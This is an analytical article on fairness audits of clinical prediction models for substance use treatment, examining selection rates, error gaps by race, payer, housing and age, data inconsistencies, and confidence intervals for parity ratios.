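Interpreting a parity ratio also requires knowing which groups it compares. Kursuncu and colleagues published group rates for race in both settings, for payment source in outpatient care only, and for living arrangement in residential care only, but none for income source or health insurance. The ratio of 0.62 for income source in residential care therefore means that the models selected one income group 62 percent as often as another, but the group selected less often could be people on public assistance, people with wages or people whose income was not recorded. The paper's discussion describes patients without insurance as disadvantaged, but the group rates behind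 that claim are for payment source, which is a separate variable from health insurance in the data.

### Race, and where patients live

| Race | Residential records | LightGBM | Random forest | Outpatient records | LightGBM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska Native | 638 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 2,629 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| American Indian | 6,431 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 30,823 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Asian | 3,338 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 12,529 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
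| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | 1,912 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 5,712 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander (combined code) | 502 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 1,609 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Black | 58,175 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 220,283 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| White | 184,335 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 755,143 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Other single race | 21,901 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 76,859 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Two or more races | 5,585 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 18,717 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
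| Unknown | 3,190 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 45,548 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The models selected Black patients more often than White patients in residential care and less often in outpatient care. Every ratio between these two groups is above 0.80. The very low ratios for race come from small groups. Alaska Natives, who have the lowest rate in all four columns, account for 0.2 percent of the records in both settings.

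The ratio of 0.19 for race in residential care depends on an even smaller group, the 502 patients recorded as "Asian or Pacific Islander". The ratio is the Alaska Native rate divided by this group's rate, which was 0.83 in the random forest but 0.25 in LightGBM. Without the group, the random forest's ratio would be 0.24. According to SAMHSA, only states that do not separate Asian patients from Pacific Islanders may use the combined code, so the group exists because of how a few states keep records. The paper also mixes the two models when it describes the range of rates in residential care, comparing the random forest's 0.83 with LightGBM's Alaska Native rate of 0.17.

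The two models may not have scored the same people. The appendix gives rates to six decimal places, enough to recover the underlying fractions for small groups. LightGBM's rate for Alaska Native residential patients is 0.172249, or 36 out of 209, and the random forest's is 0.160622, or 31 out of 193. No single group of 638 or fewer people could produce both rates. Each denominator is roughly 30 percent of 638, so the rates look like test results from two different random splits. The combined category's rate of 0.25 can't come from all 502 people either, because a quarter of 502 is not a whole number. Some of the jump from 0.25 to 0.83 could therefore come from which few patients ended up in each test set.

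Kursuncu and colleagues apply the 0.80 cut-off unevenly. For residential care, their summary names only Alaska Natives and Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders as potentially disadvantaged racial groups, but American Indian, Asian and multiracial patients and the combined category also fall below 0.80 under LightGBM. For outpatient care, the summary names only Alaska Natives, but White patients also fall below 0.80 under LightGBM when patients of unknown race are the benchmark. If the unknown group is left out, American Indians have the highest rate, 0.78, and the ratio for White patients is still only 0.76. White patients account for 65 percent of the records, so a rule that flags them as disadvantaged is probably not measuring disadvantage.

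The discussion also lists Native Americans among the groups with the lowest selection rates. That is true of American Indians in residential care, but in outpatient care the models selected them more often than patients of any other known race.

Geography may account for much of this. In residential care, both models selected only 21 percent of patients in the Pacific region (Alaska, California, Hawaii, Oregon and Washington), where many Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Asian patients live. LightGBM selected 76 percent in the East North Central states around the Great Lakes. If a model ignored race and gave every patient the average selection rate for their region, a group living wholly in the Pacific states would have a rate of 21 percent. Compared with the 63 percent rate for Black patients, that would give a parity ratio of 0.33. The actual LightGBM ratios are 0.27 for Alaska Natives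 and 0.36 for Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders.

American Indians show a similar pattern. LightGBM's selection rates for them were 0.40 in residential care and 0.78 in outpatient care, close to the rates of 0.44 and 0.77 in the Mountain states, such as Arizona and New Mexico, where many American Indians live. Region cannot fully explain the selection rates, since the rate for Alaska Native outpatients was 0.30, while the outpatient rate for the Pacific region, which includes Alaska, was 0.49.

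The Fairlearn guide illustrates this problem with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men were more likely than women to get in overall, but women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments, and only 4 of 85 departments showed a bias against women. The solution is to compare groups within each department or, here, within each region. Kursuncu and colleagues did not publish rates by race within regions. If the gap turned out to be mostly regional, it would be wrong to adjust the model by race, though the short residential stays on the Pacific coast would still need explaining.

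### Who pays

The outpatient payment results are the audit's clearest financial finding because both models rank the groups in nearly the same order and no group is tiny.

| Main payer, outpatient care | Records | LightGBM | Random forest | Ratio to Medicare, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | 18,477 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Medicaid | 291,173 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Private insurance | 31,077 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
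| Missing | 630,443 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Other government payments | 109,193 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Other | 36,293 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Self-pay | 36,829 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No charge | 16,312 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Kursuncu and colleagues take the low rates for self-paying and no-charge patients to mean that models risk underestimating how much treatment financially vulnerable people need. The table only partly supports this interpretation. Medicaid patients, who have low incomes, have the second-highest rate, above privately insured patients. Some self-paying patients are poor and uninsured, while others have money and prefer not to involve an insurer. The rates split between the three main kinds of insurance and all other payment categories, rather than by income.

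Medicare is an unusual benchmark because it mostly covers people aged 65 or older. Wang and colleagues found that older outpatients on medication stayed in treatment longer than younger ones, so part of the gap between Medicare and self-pay could reflect age, which the audit did not examine. But with Medicaid as the benchmark, the ratio for self-pay under LightGBM rises only from 0.50 to 0.56, so Medicare patients' age cannot be the main reason that self-paying patients score low.

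Insurance could also cause the difference directly. Patients whose insurer pays can afford to stay for four months, while those who pay for each session themselves may leave when their money runs out. The researchers suggest that reimbursement rules may explain the higher rates for Medicare and Medicaid patients. If so, the unfairness comes from the payment system, and the models reproduce it from the records.

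More than half of the outpatient records, 54 percent, have no payer at all, so the comparison mostly describes the states that report one.

### Housing

| Living arrangement at discharge, residential care | Records | LightGBM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 120,858 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Homeless | 45,959 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Dependent | 94,538 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Missing | 24,337 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

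Patients in dependent living include those in supervised settings, such as halfway houses and group homes, and minors who live with their families. Both models selected these patients much less often than patients who lived independently. LightGBM selected homeless patients about as often as those who lived independently, and the random forest selected them more often than either of the other groups.

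In their results, Kursuncu and colleagues correctly say that the model favors longer stays for people without a supportive home. But in the discussion they write that patients who "lack a stable living environment are adversely affected" by the predictions. The audit treats a predicted long stay as the favorable outcome throughout. By that standard, the table contradicts the statement for homeless patients but supports it for patients in dependent living.

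The parity ratio for living arrangement is as low as 0.57 because of patients whose housing was not recorded. Among patients with known housing, it would be 0.65 under LightGBM and 0.64 under the random forest, which still fails. For outpatient care, the ratios are 0.72 and 0.74, but the group rates were not published, so the audit cannot show whether homeless outpatients fared as well as homeless residential patients. There is reason to doubt it, since homeless outpatients in Wang and colleagues' cohort were less likely to stay long than outpatients who lived independently.

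These categories describe housing on the day a patient left. Denise, the invented patient from the first section, was living in a shelter when she entered treatment. If a support worker finds her a flat in her third month and she leaves treatment in her fourth, the audit counts her as living independently, but if she drops out after a week, it counts her as homeless. A long stay gives patients more time to find housing, so the published rates do not show what a model would predict for people who are homeless when they arrive.

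### Does a low selection rate mean early discharge?

The paper focuses mainly on the risk of premature discharge. If a model predicts a short stay for a patient who needs a long one, clinicians could rely on the prediction and end treatment before the patient has had the care they need. This would happen more often to patients in a group with a low selection rate.

The audit has data only on the models' predictions. No clinic used the models, and a recorded stay does not measure need. A low selection rate could also reflect a low base rate instead of missed long stays. LightGBM selected 25 percent of no-charge outpatients. If exactly those patients stayed more than 90 days, the model made no mistakes in this group. If 50 percent of the group stayed that long, it missed at least half of the long stays. Kursuncu and colleagues did not publish each group's share of long stays or its false negative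 rate, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth. Anyone could calculate the share of long stays from TEDS-D, which is a public file.

They did publish the gap between the highest and lowest false negative rates across groups for each variable, and these figures support their reading better. For payment source in outpatient care, the gap was 51 percentage points under LightGBM and 25 under the random forest. Among patients who did stay long, LightGBM therefore missed those with one kind of payer far more often than those with another. The paper doesn't identify the payers whose patients were missed most often, but they probably include those with the lowest selection rates.

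The gaps for race in residential care are so wide that they may reflect groups with only a handful of test records. The random forest's false positive rates differed by 96 percentage points, so among patients who left early, it wrongly predicted a long stay for at least 96 percent in one racial group and at most 4 percent in another. One diagnosis group in residential care, attention deficit and disruptive behavior disorders, had only 31 records in total. Its rates are exactly 2/7 and 3/7, so its test set probably held seven patients. The paper names this group as a particular concern.

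The published error gaps for health insurance are inconsistent. The equalized odds difference should equal the larger of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates. For outpatients under the random forest, both gaps are 0.12 but the equalized odds difference is 0.20, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

The type of program also affects what a short stay means. The residential data combine short-term and long-term programs, so a patient who completes a 28-day program as planned counts as a short stay. Program type is not among the 28 predictors, though state, payer and diagnosis probably carry some information about it. If patients in one region mostly enter 28-day programs, that region can have a low selection rate even if nobody leaves early. A transfer to another level of care can also look like a short stay. Wang and colleagues excluded transfers and compared error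 rates instead of selection rates, while Kursuncu and colleagues do not mention excluding them.

Kursuncu and colleagues also recommend measures such as tuning models on local data in regions with low selection rates and showing clinicians the false negative rate for patients with particular characteristics. They describe several ways to make a model fairer but did not test them.

### Figures that cannot all be right

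As the previous section showed, a model's error rate cannot be smaller than the gap between its selection rate and the base rate, but in the residential figures it is smaller. The table shows the same check for all four audited models.

| Model | Base rate | Selection rate | Highest possible accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential, LightGBM | 33% | 57% | 76% | 81% |
| Residential, random forest | 33% | 61% | 72% | 81% |
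| Outpatient, LightGBM | 36% | 58% | 78% | 76% |
| Outpatient, random forest | 36% | 65% | 71% | 77% |

Three of the four are impossible if the figures describe the same patients. The researchers do not explain this, but the tables support the earlier suspicion that the figures come from rebalanced data. A model that correctly classifies 81 percent of both long and short stays would select 39 percent of patients in the real residential data but 50 percent in balanced data. The published rates of 57 and 61 percent are closer to 50 percent.

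Kursuncu and colleagues say they balanced only the training data, after setting the test data aside. One of their methods, SMOTE, adds artificial records that blend the features of similar real ones. The balanced training sets have 202,856 residential and 829,750 outpatient records, in each case 70.9 percent of the total in the appendix's race table. That is close to the 70 percent they assigned to training, which suggests that they balanced the whole file before splitting it. If so, the test data would have included artificial records, or records closely related to those in the training data, and the reported accuracy would be too high for real patients.

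Balancing also changes the parity ratios. Raising the share of long stays from 33 to 50 percent roughly doubles the weight of each long stay. If 20 percent of patients in one group and 40 percent in another have long stays, balancing raises those shares to about 34 and 57 percent, and a perfect model's parity ratio rises from 0.50 to about 0.59. The gaps in the real population could therefore be wider than the published ones.

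Artificial records can also make group membership unreliable. TEDS-D stores race as a number, with 2 for American Indian, 3 for the combined Asian or Pacific Islander code and 4 for Black. If SMOTE treats these codes as quantities, it can blend a 2 and a 4 into a 3, creating a patient of a race that neither original patient had. There are ways to prevent this, but the researchers do not say whether they used one.

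The stated number of outpatient episodes, 1,048,575, is exactly the number of records that fit in an Excel worksheet, which has 1,048,576 rows, when one row holds the column names. The race table in the appendix, however, adds up to 1,169,852 outpatient records. A spreadsheet may have cut off the end of the file at some stage, although balancing could also explain the different total. If rows were lost, the effect depends on how the file was sorted. If it was sorted by state, the cut would have removed whole states, and with them much of the evidence on any racial group concentrated there.

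The residential totals do not match either. The appendix's race table has 286,007 records, but the stated sample is 305,450. The total also varies between tables, from 285,692 for living arrangement to 286,118 for region, although each table should count every episode once.

### Predictors from the day of discharge

Kursuncu and colleagues present length-of-stay models as an aid for deciding when to discharge a patient. Eight of their 28 predictors become known only when the patient leaves:

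- the reason for discharge
- the main and second substance at discharge
- how often the patient was using the main substance
- employment, housing and recent arrests at discharge
- recent attendance at self-help groups.

The reason for discharge is the most serious of these, because it records whether the patient completed treatment, dropped out or moved elsewhere. It can be entered only after the stay is over, when its length is already known. A clinic therefore could not run these models at admission or halfway through treatment. A version without the eight predictors would probably be less accurate, and its parity ratios could be higher or lower than the published ones.

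The models seem to have learned differences in record-keeping from at least one discharge field. When outpatients are grouped by substance at discharge, LightGBM's selection rate is highest, at 0.83, for the 134,080 patients for whom that field is missing. The rate is 0.47 for patients recorded as using no substance. There is no obvious clinical reason for this gap, and a more plausible explanation is that some states or programs with long stays tend to leave the field blank. The missing group is then the benchmark for every other group, including the 721 barbiturate users, whose rate of 0.17 produces the lowest parity ratio in the outpatient audit.

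## Do the models make more mistakes for some patients than for others?

Selection rates don't measure how often a model is wrong. Wang and colleagues compared predictions with recorded outcomes and found similar overall accuracy for Black and White patients. The error rates of their most accurate model imply that it misjudged dropout in about 36 percent of Black patients' episodes and 38 percent of White patients' episodes. Overall accuracy alone would not have shown that most of the errors for Black patients were false alarms, while most of those for White patients were missed dropouts.

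### The patients and the models

The study covers TEDS-D episodes that ended between 2015 and 2019. It includes adults in outpatient care who used heroin or other opioids and whose treatment plan on admission included medication for opioid use disorder. The file shows whether medication was planned but not which drug. Wang and colleagues excluded transfers. They also excluded patients not recorded as Black or White, because the other racial groups were small. White patients account for 84 percent of the remaining 366,825 episodes.

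The researchers trained separate models for two outcomes:

- Premature discontinuation, or dropout, means that the patient left for unknown reasons, lost contact, failed to return from leave or stayed away so long that the facility closed the case. This happened in 54.1 percent of episodes.
- Retention means a stay of more than 180 days, which happened in 38.6 percent.

Every ending other than dropout counts as "no dropout", including completed treatment, expulsion, jail and death. A patient wrongly predicted to drop out therefore didn't necessarily do well.

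All 25 predictors were known at admission, so these models, unlike the length-of-stay models in the previous section, could in principle run on a patient's first day. The researchers tried logistic regression (a weighted sum of the predictors), a random forest, gradient-boosted trees (the same family as LightGBM) and a neural network. They trained each model on 70 percent of the episodes, tested it on the rest and averaged the results over ten runs.

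None of the models was accurate. The AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.69 for dropout and from 0.66 to 0.68 for retention, where guessing would give 0.5. Wang and colleagues say this is because outpatients largely manage their own attendance and TEDS-D has no information about social support or whether patients take their medication.

### Errors by race

The table shows the results for dropout.

| Model | AUC | False positive rate, White | False positive rate, Black | True positive rate, White | True positive rate, Black |
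|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 35% | 65% | 57% | 82% |
| Random forest | 0.69 | 28% | 54% | 54% | 76% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.69 | 30% | 57% | 56% | 79% |
| Neural network | 0.66 | 29% | 57% | 51% | 75% |

In every model, the false positive rate was 25 to 30 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients, and the true positive rate was 22 to 25 points higher. The study includes 23,035 episodes in which a Black patient did not drop out. The gradient-boosted trees would wrongly flag about 13,100 of them, compared with about 6,900 if the false positive rate were the same as for White patients.

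The models ranked Black patients against each other almost as well as they ranked White patients. For the gradient-boosted trees, Wang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.67 among Black patients and 0.69 among White patients. The errors differ mainly because Black patients have higher scores overall, so more of them exceed the threshold, both among those who later drop out and among those who don't.

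The models also predicted long stays more readily for Black patients. False positive rates for retention were about 14 to 15 percentage points higher than for White patients, and true positive rates were 21 to 24 percentage points higher.

### How a small difference becomes a large gap

Dropout was only 7 points more common among Black patients (60.2 against 53.0 percent), but an extreme case shows how this difference could produce a 27-point gap in false positive rates. Suppose a model uses only race to predict dropout. It gives every Black patient a score of 0.60 and every White patient a score of 0.53, and both scores are correct on average. With a threshold of 0.55, it flags every Black patient and no White patients, so the false positive rates are 100 percent and 0 percent. A perfect model would have no false positives in either group.

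Real models lie between these extremes. A weak model has little information to tell patients apart, so its scores cluster around the base rate. If the threshold is also near the base rate, a small shift in one group's scores moves many patients across it.

A standard simplification gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Assume that the model's scores are calibrated in both groups, that the threshold is 0.50 and that the underlying scores of patients with and without the outcome form two bell curves of equal width. Let d be the distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations. For a group with base rate p,

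false positive rate = Φ( ln(p / (1 − p)) / d − d / 2 )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUC of 0.69 corresponds to d = 0.70, and an AUC of 0.90 to d = 1.81. The base rate enters the formula divided by d, so the weaker the model, the more the base rate matters. With the base rates for dropout, the false positive rates at an AUC of 0.69 would be 43 percent for White patients and 59 percent for Black patients, a gap of 16 points. At an AUC of 0.90 they would be 20 and 25 percent, a gap of only 5 points.

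The next table compares the gaps this formula predicts with those the gradient-boosted trees produced. The first group in each pair has the higher rate.

| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Predicted gap in false positives | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout: Black and White | 60.2% and 53.0% | 16 points | 27 points |
| Dropout: Hispanic and non-Hispanic | 59.5% and 53.7% | 13 | 15 |
| Dropout: aged 55 or over and 18 to 24 | 57.9% and 54.2% | 9 | 10 |
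| Retention: Black and White | 43.1% and 37.8% | 9 | 15 |
| Retention: Hispanic and non-Hispanic | 42.6% and 38.3% | 7 | 8 |
| Retention: aged 55 or over and 18 to 24 | 50.1% and 34.6% | 28 | 36 |

Men and women had nearly the same base rates for both outcomes, and their error rates differed by less than 3 points.

Base rates and low accuracy can explain most of the gaps by ethnicity and the age gap for dropout, but only about three-fifths of the racial gaps. The rest could arise because the models overstate Black patients' risk, or because Black patients' scores are spread differently from the bell curves assumed here. Checking calibration within each group would help distinguish these explanations. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) focuses on calibration for this kind of comparison, whereas Wang and colleagues compared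 error rates and AUCs.

The largest gap is between age groups in predictions of retention. The gradient-boosted trees' error rates imply that the model predicted a stay of more than 180 days for 13 percent of patients aged 18 to 24 and 56 percent of those aged 55 or over. In fact, 35 percent of the younger patients and 50 percent of the older ones stayed that long. Of those who did, the model identified 22 percent in the younger group and 67 percent in the older group. Because almost exactly half of the older patients had long stays, a threshold of 0.50 would fall near the middle of their scores, while most younger patients' scores would fall below it.

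(The appendix gives patients aged 18 to 24 the same false positive rates for retention as those aged 25 to 54, to four decimal places, which must be a copying error. The figures used here for the youngest group come from the ratios that the researchers published separately.)

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even models that perform as well as possible for every group will generally perform unequally when the groups' data differ. Unequal error rates alone are therefore weak evidence that a developer did something wrong, but a false alarm affects a patient the same way whatever its cause.

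### Likely to leave and likely to stay

The models over-predict both dropout and long stays for Black patients. These errors can occur together because dropout depends on why treatment ended, while retention depends on when it ended. A patient who attends for seven months and then stops coming counts as both a dropout and a long stay.

Both outcomes were more common among Black patients. Their rates, 60.2 and 43.1 percent, add up to more than 100 percent, so at least 3 percent of their episodes, and probably many more, must have lasted more than 180 days and then ended in dropout. White patients' rates add up to 90.8 percent, so at least 9 percent of their episodes ended within 180 days for a reason other than dropout, such as completion, expulsion or jail.

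Black patients have higher base rates for both outcomes, so the mechanism described above raises their scores for both. A clinic using both models would often see the same Black patient flagged both as likely to stay for six months and as likely to drop out. Both predictions could be true, but staff would need to know how the outcomes were defined to make sense of them.

### What the models relied on

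Wang and colleagues calculated SHAP values for the gradient-boosted trees to see which predictors mattered. A SHAP value is how much one predictor raises or lowers a patient's score relative to the average score. The most influential predictors included region, the referral source, whether the program was intensive, how often the patient used opioids and whether the patient also had a mental disorder.

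Race had a relatively strong influence on the dropout score, mostly raising it for Black patients and lowering it for White patients. Age mattered more for retention, where being 55 or over raised the score most. SHAP values describe how a model calculates its score, so they do not show that race or age causes anyone to leave or stay.

The researchers then trained the models again without the sensitive predictors. The table gives the range across the four models.

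| Predictor removed | Outcome | Gap in false positives before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Dropout | 25 to 30 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Race | Retention | 14 to 15 | 8 to 11 |
| Ethnicity | Dropout | 11 to 17 | 4 to 8 |
| Age | Dropout | 7 to 13 | 18 to 23 |
| Age | Retention | 33 to 45 | 15 to 17 |

Removing race from the predictors shrank the gap between Black and White patients by about half for dropout. The rest remained because other predictors carry some of the same information. Accuracy barely fell, with AUCs dropping by about 0.002 at most. Wang and colleagues infer that the models had used race as a shortcut.

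Removing age from the models widened the age gap for dropout. The likely reason is that older patients had other characteristics that the models associated with dropout, and the models had used age to correct for this. Without age, they overestimated older patients' risk even more. Removing a sensitive predictor can therefore harm the group that the removal was meant to protect.

Wang and colleagues also compared the Black and White patients who the gradient-boosted trees wrongly predicted would drop out. More of the Black patients were 55 or over (30 against 6 percent), were unemployed (84 against 73 percent) and had used heroin (91 against 81 percent), while fewer injected drugs (28 against 59 percent). The researchers take this as a sign that the model had learned social patterns instead of clinical risk. The comparison can't show that, because they did not publish the same figures for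 all Black and all White patients in the study. If the Black patients in the study are older and more often unemployed overall, the wrongly flagged ones will be too.

Region may also contribute. In the West, 69.6 percent of episodes ended in dropout and 46.3 percent lasted more than 180 days. Both rates are also high among Black patients, but the West's differences from the rest of the country are larger. The researchers examined combinations of race, age and ethnicity but did not compare Black and White patients within regions.

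### The gap after 2020

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with episodes from 2020 to 2023 and described the fairness patterns as similar, although the racial gap was much smaller. The equalized odds difference (the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates) fell from 25–30 points to 14–18 points for dropout, and from 21–24 points to 13–15 points for retention. The ethnic gaps shrank to 7 points or less. The age gap for retention remained very large, at 41–61 points.

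The models also became better at predicting dropout, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.74, though not at predicting retention. More accurate predictions would narrow the gaps somewhat, but a rise in AUC from 0.69 to 0.74 is too small to halve them. The base rates may have moved closer together, or the mix of states and patients may have changed. The equalized odds difference has no sign, so it does not show which group had the higher error rates in the later years.

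### Housing, insurance and income

The models used patients' housing at admission as a predictor, but Wang and colleagues did not compare error rates by housing. That comparison is worth making because homeless patients dropped out in 60.5 percent of episodes and patients living independently in 53.6 percent, nearly the same difference as between Black and White patients. If the same mechanism applies, the models produce many more false alarms about dropout for homeless patients. For retention, they would miss more of the homeless patients who stay, since long stays were less common in that group. Another team could check this in the public file.

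The study has no results by insurance or income either. The researchers dropped any variable missing from more than 20 percent of episodes, which probably removed both. The large differences by payer in the length-of-stay audit have therefore not been checked using error rates. The researchers could have used employment and education, which were predictors in the study, as rough substitutes, but they did not audit them.

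### Do other opioid models err in the same direction?

A model from the University of Pittsburgh makes more mistakes for some patients than for others. In *Development and evaluation of a machine learning model to predict acute care*, Xue, Yin and colleagues (2025) used data on 20,983 adults with Medicaid in a Pennsylvania treatment program for opioid use disorder to predict hospital admissions and emergency visits for the disorder. Their best model had an AUC of 0.77, a true positive rate of 68.2 percent and a false positive rate of 30.0 percent. Because these admissions and visits were rare, only 8.3 percent of its positive predictions were correct.

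That model missed fewer cases and raised more false alarms among racial and ethnic minority patients than among White patients. The abstract gives the direction of these gaps but not their size. Xue and colleagues conclude that the model is fairer than earlier ones for opioid use disorder, but their figures for risk groups are hard to reconcile. If 6 percent of patients were high-risk and 40.7 percent of those had an event, the high-risk group would account for about 23 percent of all patients with events, not the 44 percent reported.

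*Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among surgical patients and offers the same explanation. The model it examined predicts who will still be using opioids well after an operation. It detected more of the true cases among Black patients but also gave them more false alarms. The outcome was more common among Black patients (26 against 20 percent), which the researchers say may have raised their scores relative to a fixed threshold. The differences in performance shrank when the researchers compared Black patients with White patients who had similar characteristics.

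Two other models missed Black patients more often. The older one is a classifier that searches hospital notes for signs of opioid misuse. Its developers trained it at Loyola University Medical Center, and *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* (Afshar, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) tested it at a second hospital system, Rush University Medical Center. *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier* (Thompson, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) then audited it on the original 1,000 records and 53,974 from the external validation. Among patients with opioid misuse, the classifier missed 32 percent of Black patients and 17 percent of White patients.

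The Black patients whom the classifier missed had higher risk scores for death and readmission than the White patients it missed, and a higher risk score for death than the Black patients it correctly identified. The words that influenced the classifier most, such as "heroin", were similar across groups, so the audit did not find an obvious cause for the gap in missed cases. Recalibrating the classifier afterwards removed the gap with little change in other errors.

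Newer text classifiers can have the same kind of gap. *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, a study of discharge summaries from an Australian hospital, reports a true positive rate of 88 percent for patients under 52 and 54 percent for older patients.

The second model that missed Black patients more often predicts whether people with an opioid prescription will be diagnosed with opioid use disorder within three months. *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm* describes how its developers built it from Florida health records. When the model flagged the 10% of patients with the highest scores, its false negative rate was 1.23 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, while false positive rates were nearly equal. The developers counted any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 as acceptable, so the model narrowly passed. Only 41 of the 218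 patients it correctly flagged were Black, so the ratio is imprecise. Error rates were similar across races in a second hospital system, in Pittsburgh.

| Model | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout (Wang and colleagues) | 21% of Black, 44% of White patients | 57% of Black, 30% of White patients |
| Stay over 180 days (Wang and colleagues) | 47% of Black, 71% of White patients | 27% of Black, 12% of White patients |
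| Acute care (Xue and colleagues) | Lower rate in minority groups | Higher rate in minority groups |
| Opioid use after surgery (Ladhania and colleagues) | Lower rate in Black patients | Higher rate in Black patients |
| Misuse in hospital notes (Thompson and colleagues) | 32% of Black, 17% of White patients | Not the focus of the audit |
| New diagnosis (*Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm*) | Rate 1.23 times as high in Black patients | About equal |

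Differences in base rates may explain some of the disagreement. Groups in which the outcome is more common tend to have fewer missed cases and more false alarms, as Black patients did in the dropout and surgery studies. Whether this also explains the Pennsylvania result depends on how common acute events were in each racial group.

Another possible explanation is that the hospital classifier could detect misuse only from clinicians' notes, so it would miss patients whose drug use the staff had not asked about or had described vaguely. A model that predicts dropout from an admission form doesn't depend on such notes. This is a guess, because there are so few audits to compare. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, a review of the field, describes fairness evaluations as still uncommon.

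## How sure can an audit be about small groups and missing records?

The same parity ratio can be solid evidence or mostly chance, depending on how many patients are behind each rate and how many records lack the field that assigns patients to groups. Kursuncu and colleagues published 52 parity ratios for whole variables without any margins of error, although some groups were tiny.

### A margin of error for a ratio

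A selection rate depends partly on which patients happen to be in the test set. A 95 percent confidence interval allows for this: over many repeated samples, 95 percent of intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. A ratio cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit, so statisticians calculate the interval on its logarithm and then convert back. For selection rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ patients, the standard error of the logarithm is

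SE = √[ (1 − p₁) / (n₁ × p₁) + (1 − p₂) / (n₂ × p₂) ]

Suppose a model selects 30 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, with 200 patients in each. The ratio is 0.75, and the standard error of its natural logarithm is √(0.70 / 60 + 0.60 / 80) = 0.138. About 95 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center, so we multiply 0.138 by 1.96 to get 0.271. The limits of the 95 percent confidence interval are 0.75 × e^(−0.271) = 0.57 and 0.75 × e^(0.271) = 0.98. The true ratio could be far below 0.80 or close to 1, so we cannot tell from this audit whether the model passes the four-fifths rule.

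| Patients in each group | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.98 |
| 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| 20,000 | 0.75 | 0.73 to 0.77 |

If the true ratio is 0.75, an audit needs about 3,500 patients in each group to have an even chance that the confidence interval falls entirely below 0.80. Adding patients to only one group helps much less. If the group with the higher rate grows to 20,000 and the other stays at 200, the interval still runs from 0.61 to 0.93.

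An audit can still reach a clear result for a small group when the gap is large. LightGBM's residential test data probably included only 209 Alaska Native patients, but their selection rate was 0.27 times that of Black patients, with an interval of about 0.20 to 0.37. Chance in which patients were in the test data therefore cannot explain the low rate, though region still might. The same model selected two of the seven or so patients with attention deficit or disruptive behavior disorders. Their rate was 0.40 times that of patients with alcohol dependence, with an interval of about 0.12 to 1.28, so the true ratio could be far below parity or somewhat above it. The interval formula is only rough with so few patients, and it fails if the model selects nobody, because zero has no logarithm.

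These intervals are calculated as if every record were a separate patient, but TEDS-D includes repeat episodes, so the true intervals are wider. This matters little for the largest comparisons. In the dropout study described earlier, the 27-point gap in false positive rates between Black and White patients has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. If every patient appeared three times with the same result each time, the margin would be 2.2 points.

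The intervals also don't account for randomness in training. Two models of similar accuracy can produce very different results for a small group, as may have happened with the combined Asian or Pacific Islander category.

### When an audit finds nothing

Error rates are harder to estimate than selection rates because each error rate uses only some of the patients. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that the effective sample for a true positive rate is the number of patients with the outcome. Of 200 residential patients, about 66 will stay more than 30 days. If the model identifies about 75 percent of long stays, an audit comparing two groups of 200 patients would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of about 21 percentage points.

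Roy and colleagues give three reasons an audit might find no gap: none exists, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. The result looks the same in each case. They tested their audit software on simulated patients, covering 16 diseases and 15 grouping variables. How often a variable's gap reached statistical significance correlated more strongly with the gap's size relative to the smallest gap the data could detect (rank correlation 0.78) than with its raw size (0.56). The simulation cannot show the size of gaps in real clinics.

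When a group has few patients, the result of an audit can depend on who has the burden of proof. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) compares an optimist, who presumes that a model is fair, with a pessimist, who presumes that it is not. Data from a very small group can hardly overturn either presumption. If the interval for the parity ratio is 0.57 to 0.98, the optimist can keep believing that the ratio is above 0.80, and the pessimist that it is below.

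### Why the lowest rate over the highest exaggerates

Suppose a model's long-run selection rate is 30 percent in each of ten groups, and an audit includes 100 patients per group. Chance alone gives the observed rates a standard deviation of √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 4.6 percentage points. The lowest of the ten rates is typically about 23 percent and the highest about 37 percent, so the parity ratio is about 0.62. The model would fail the four-fifths rule in roughly 99 out of 100 such audits, even though its long-run rates are equal. The typical ratio rises to 0.84 with two groups of 100 and to 0.95 with ten groups of 10,000.

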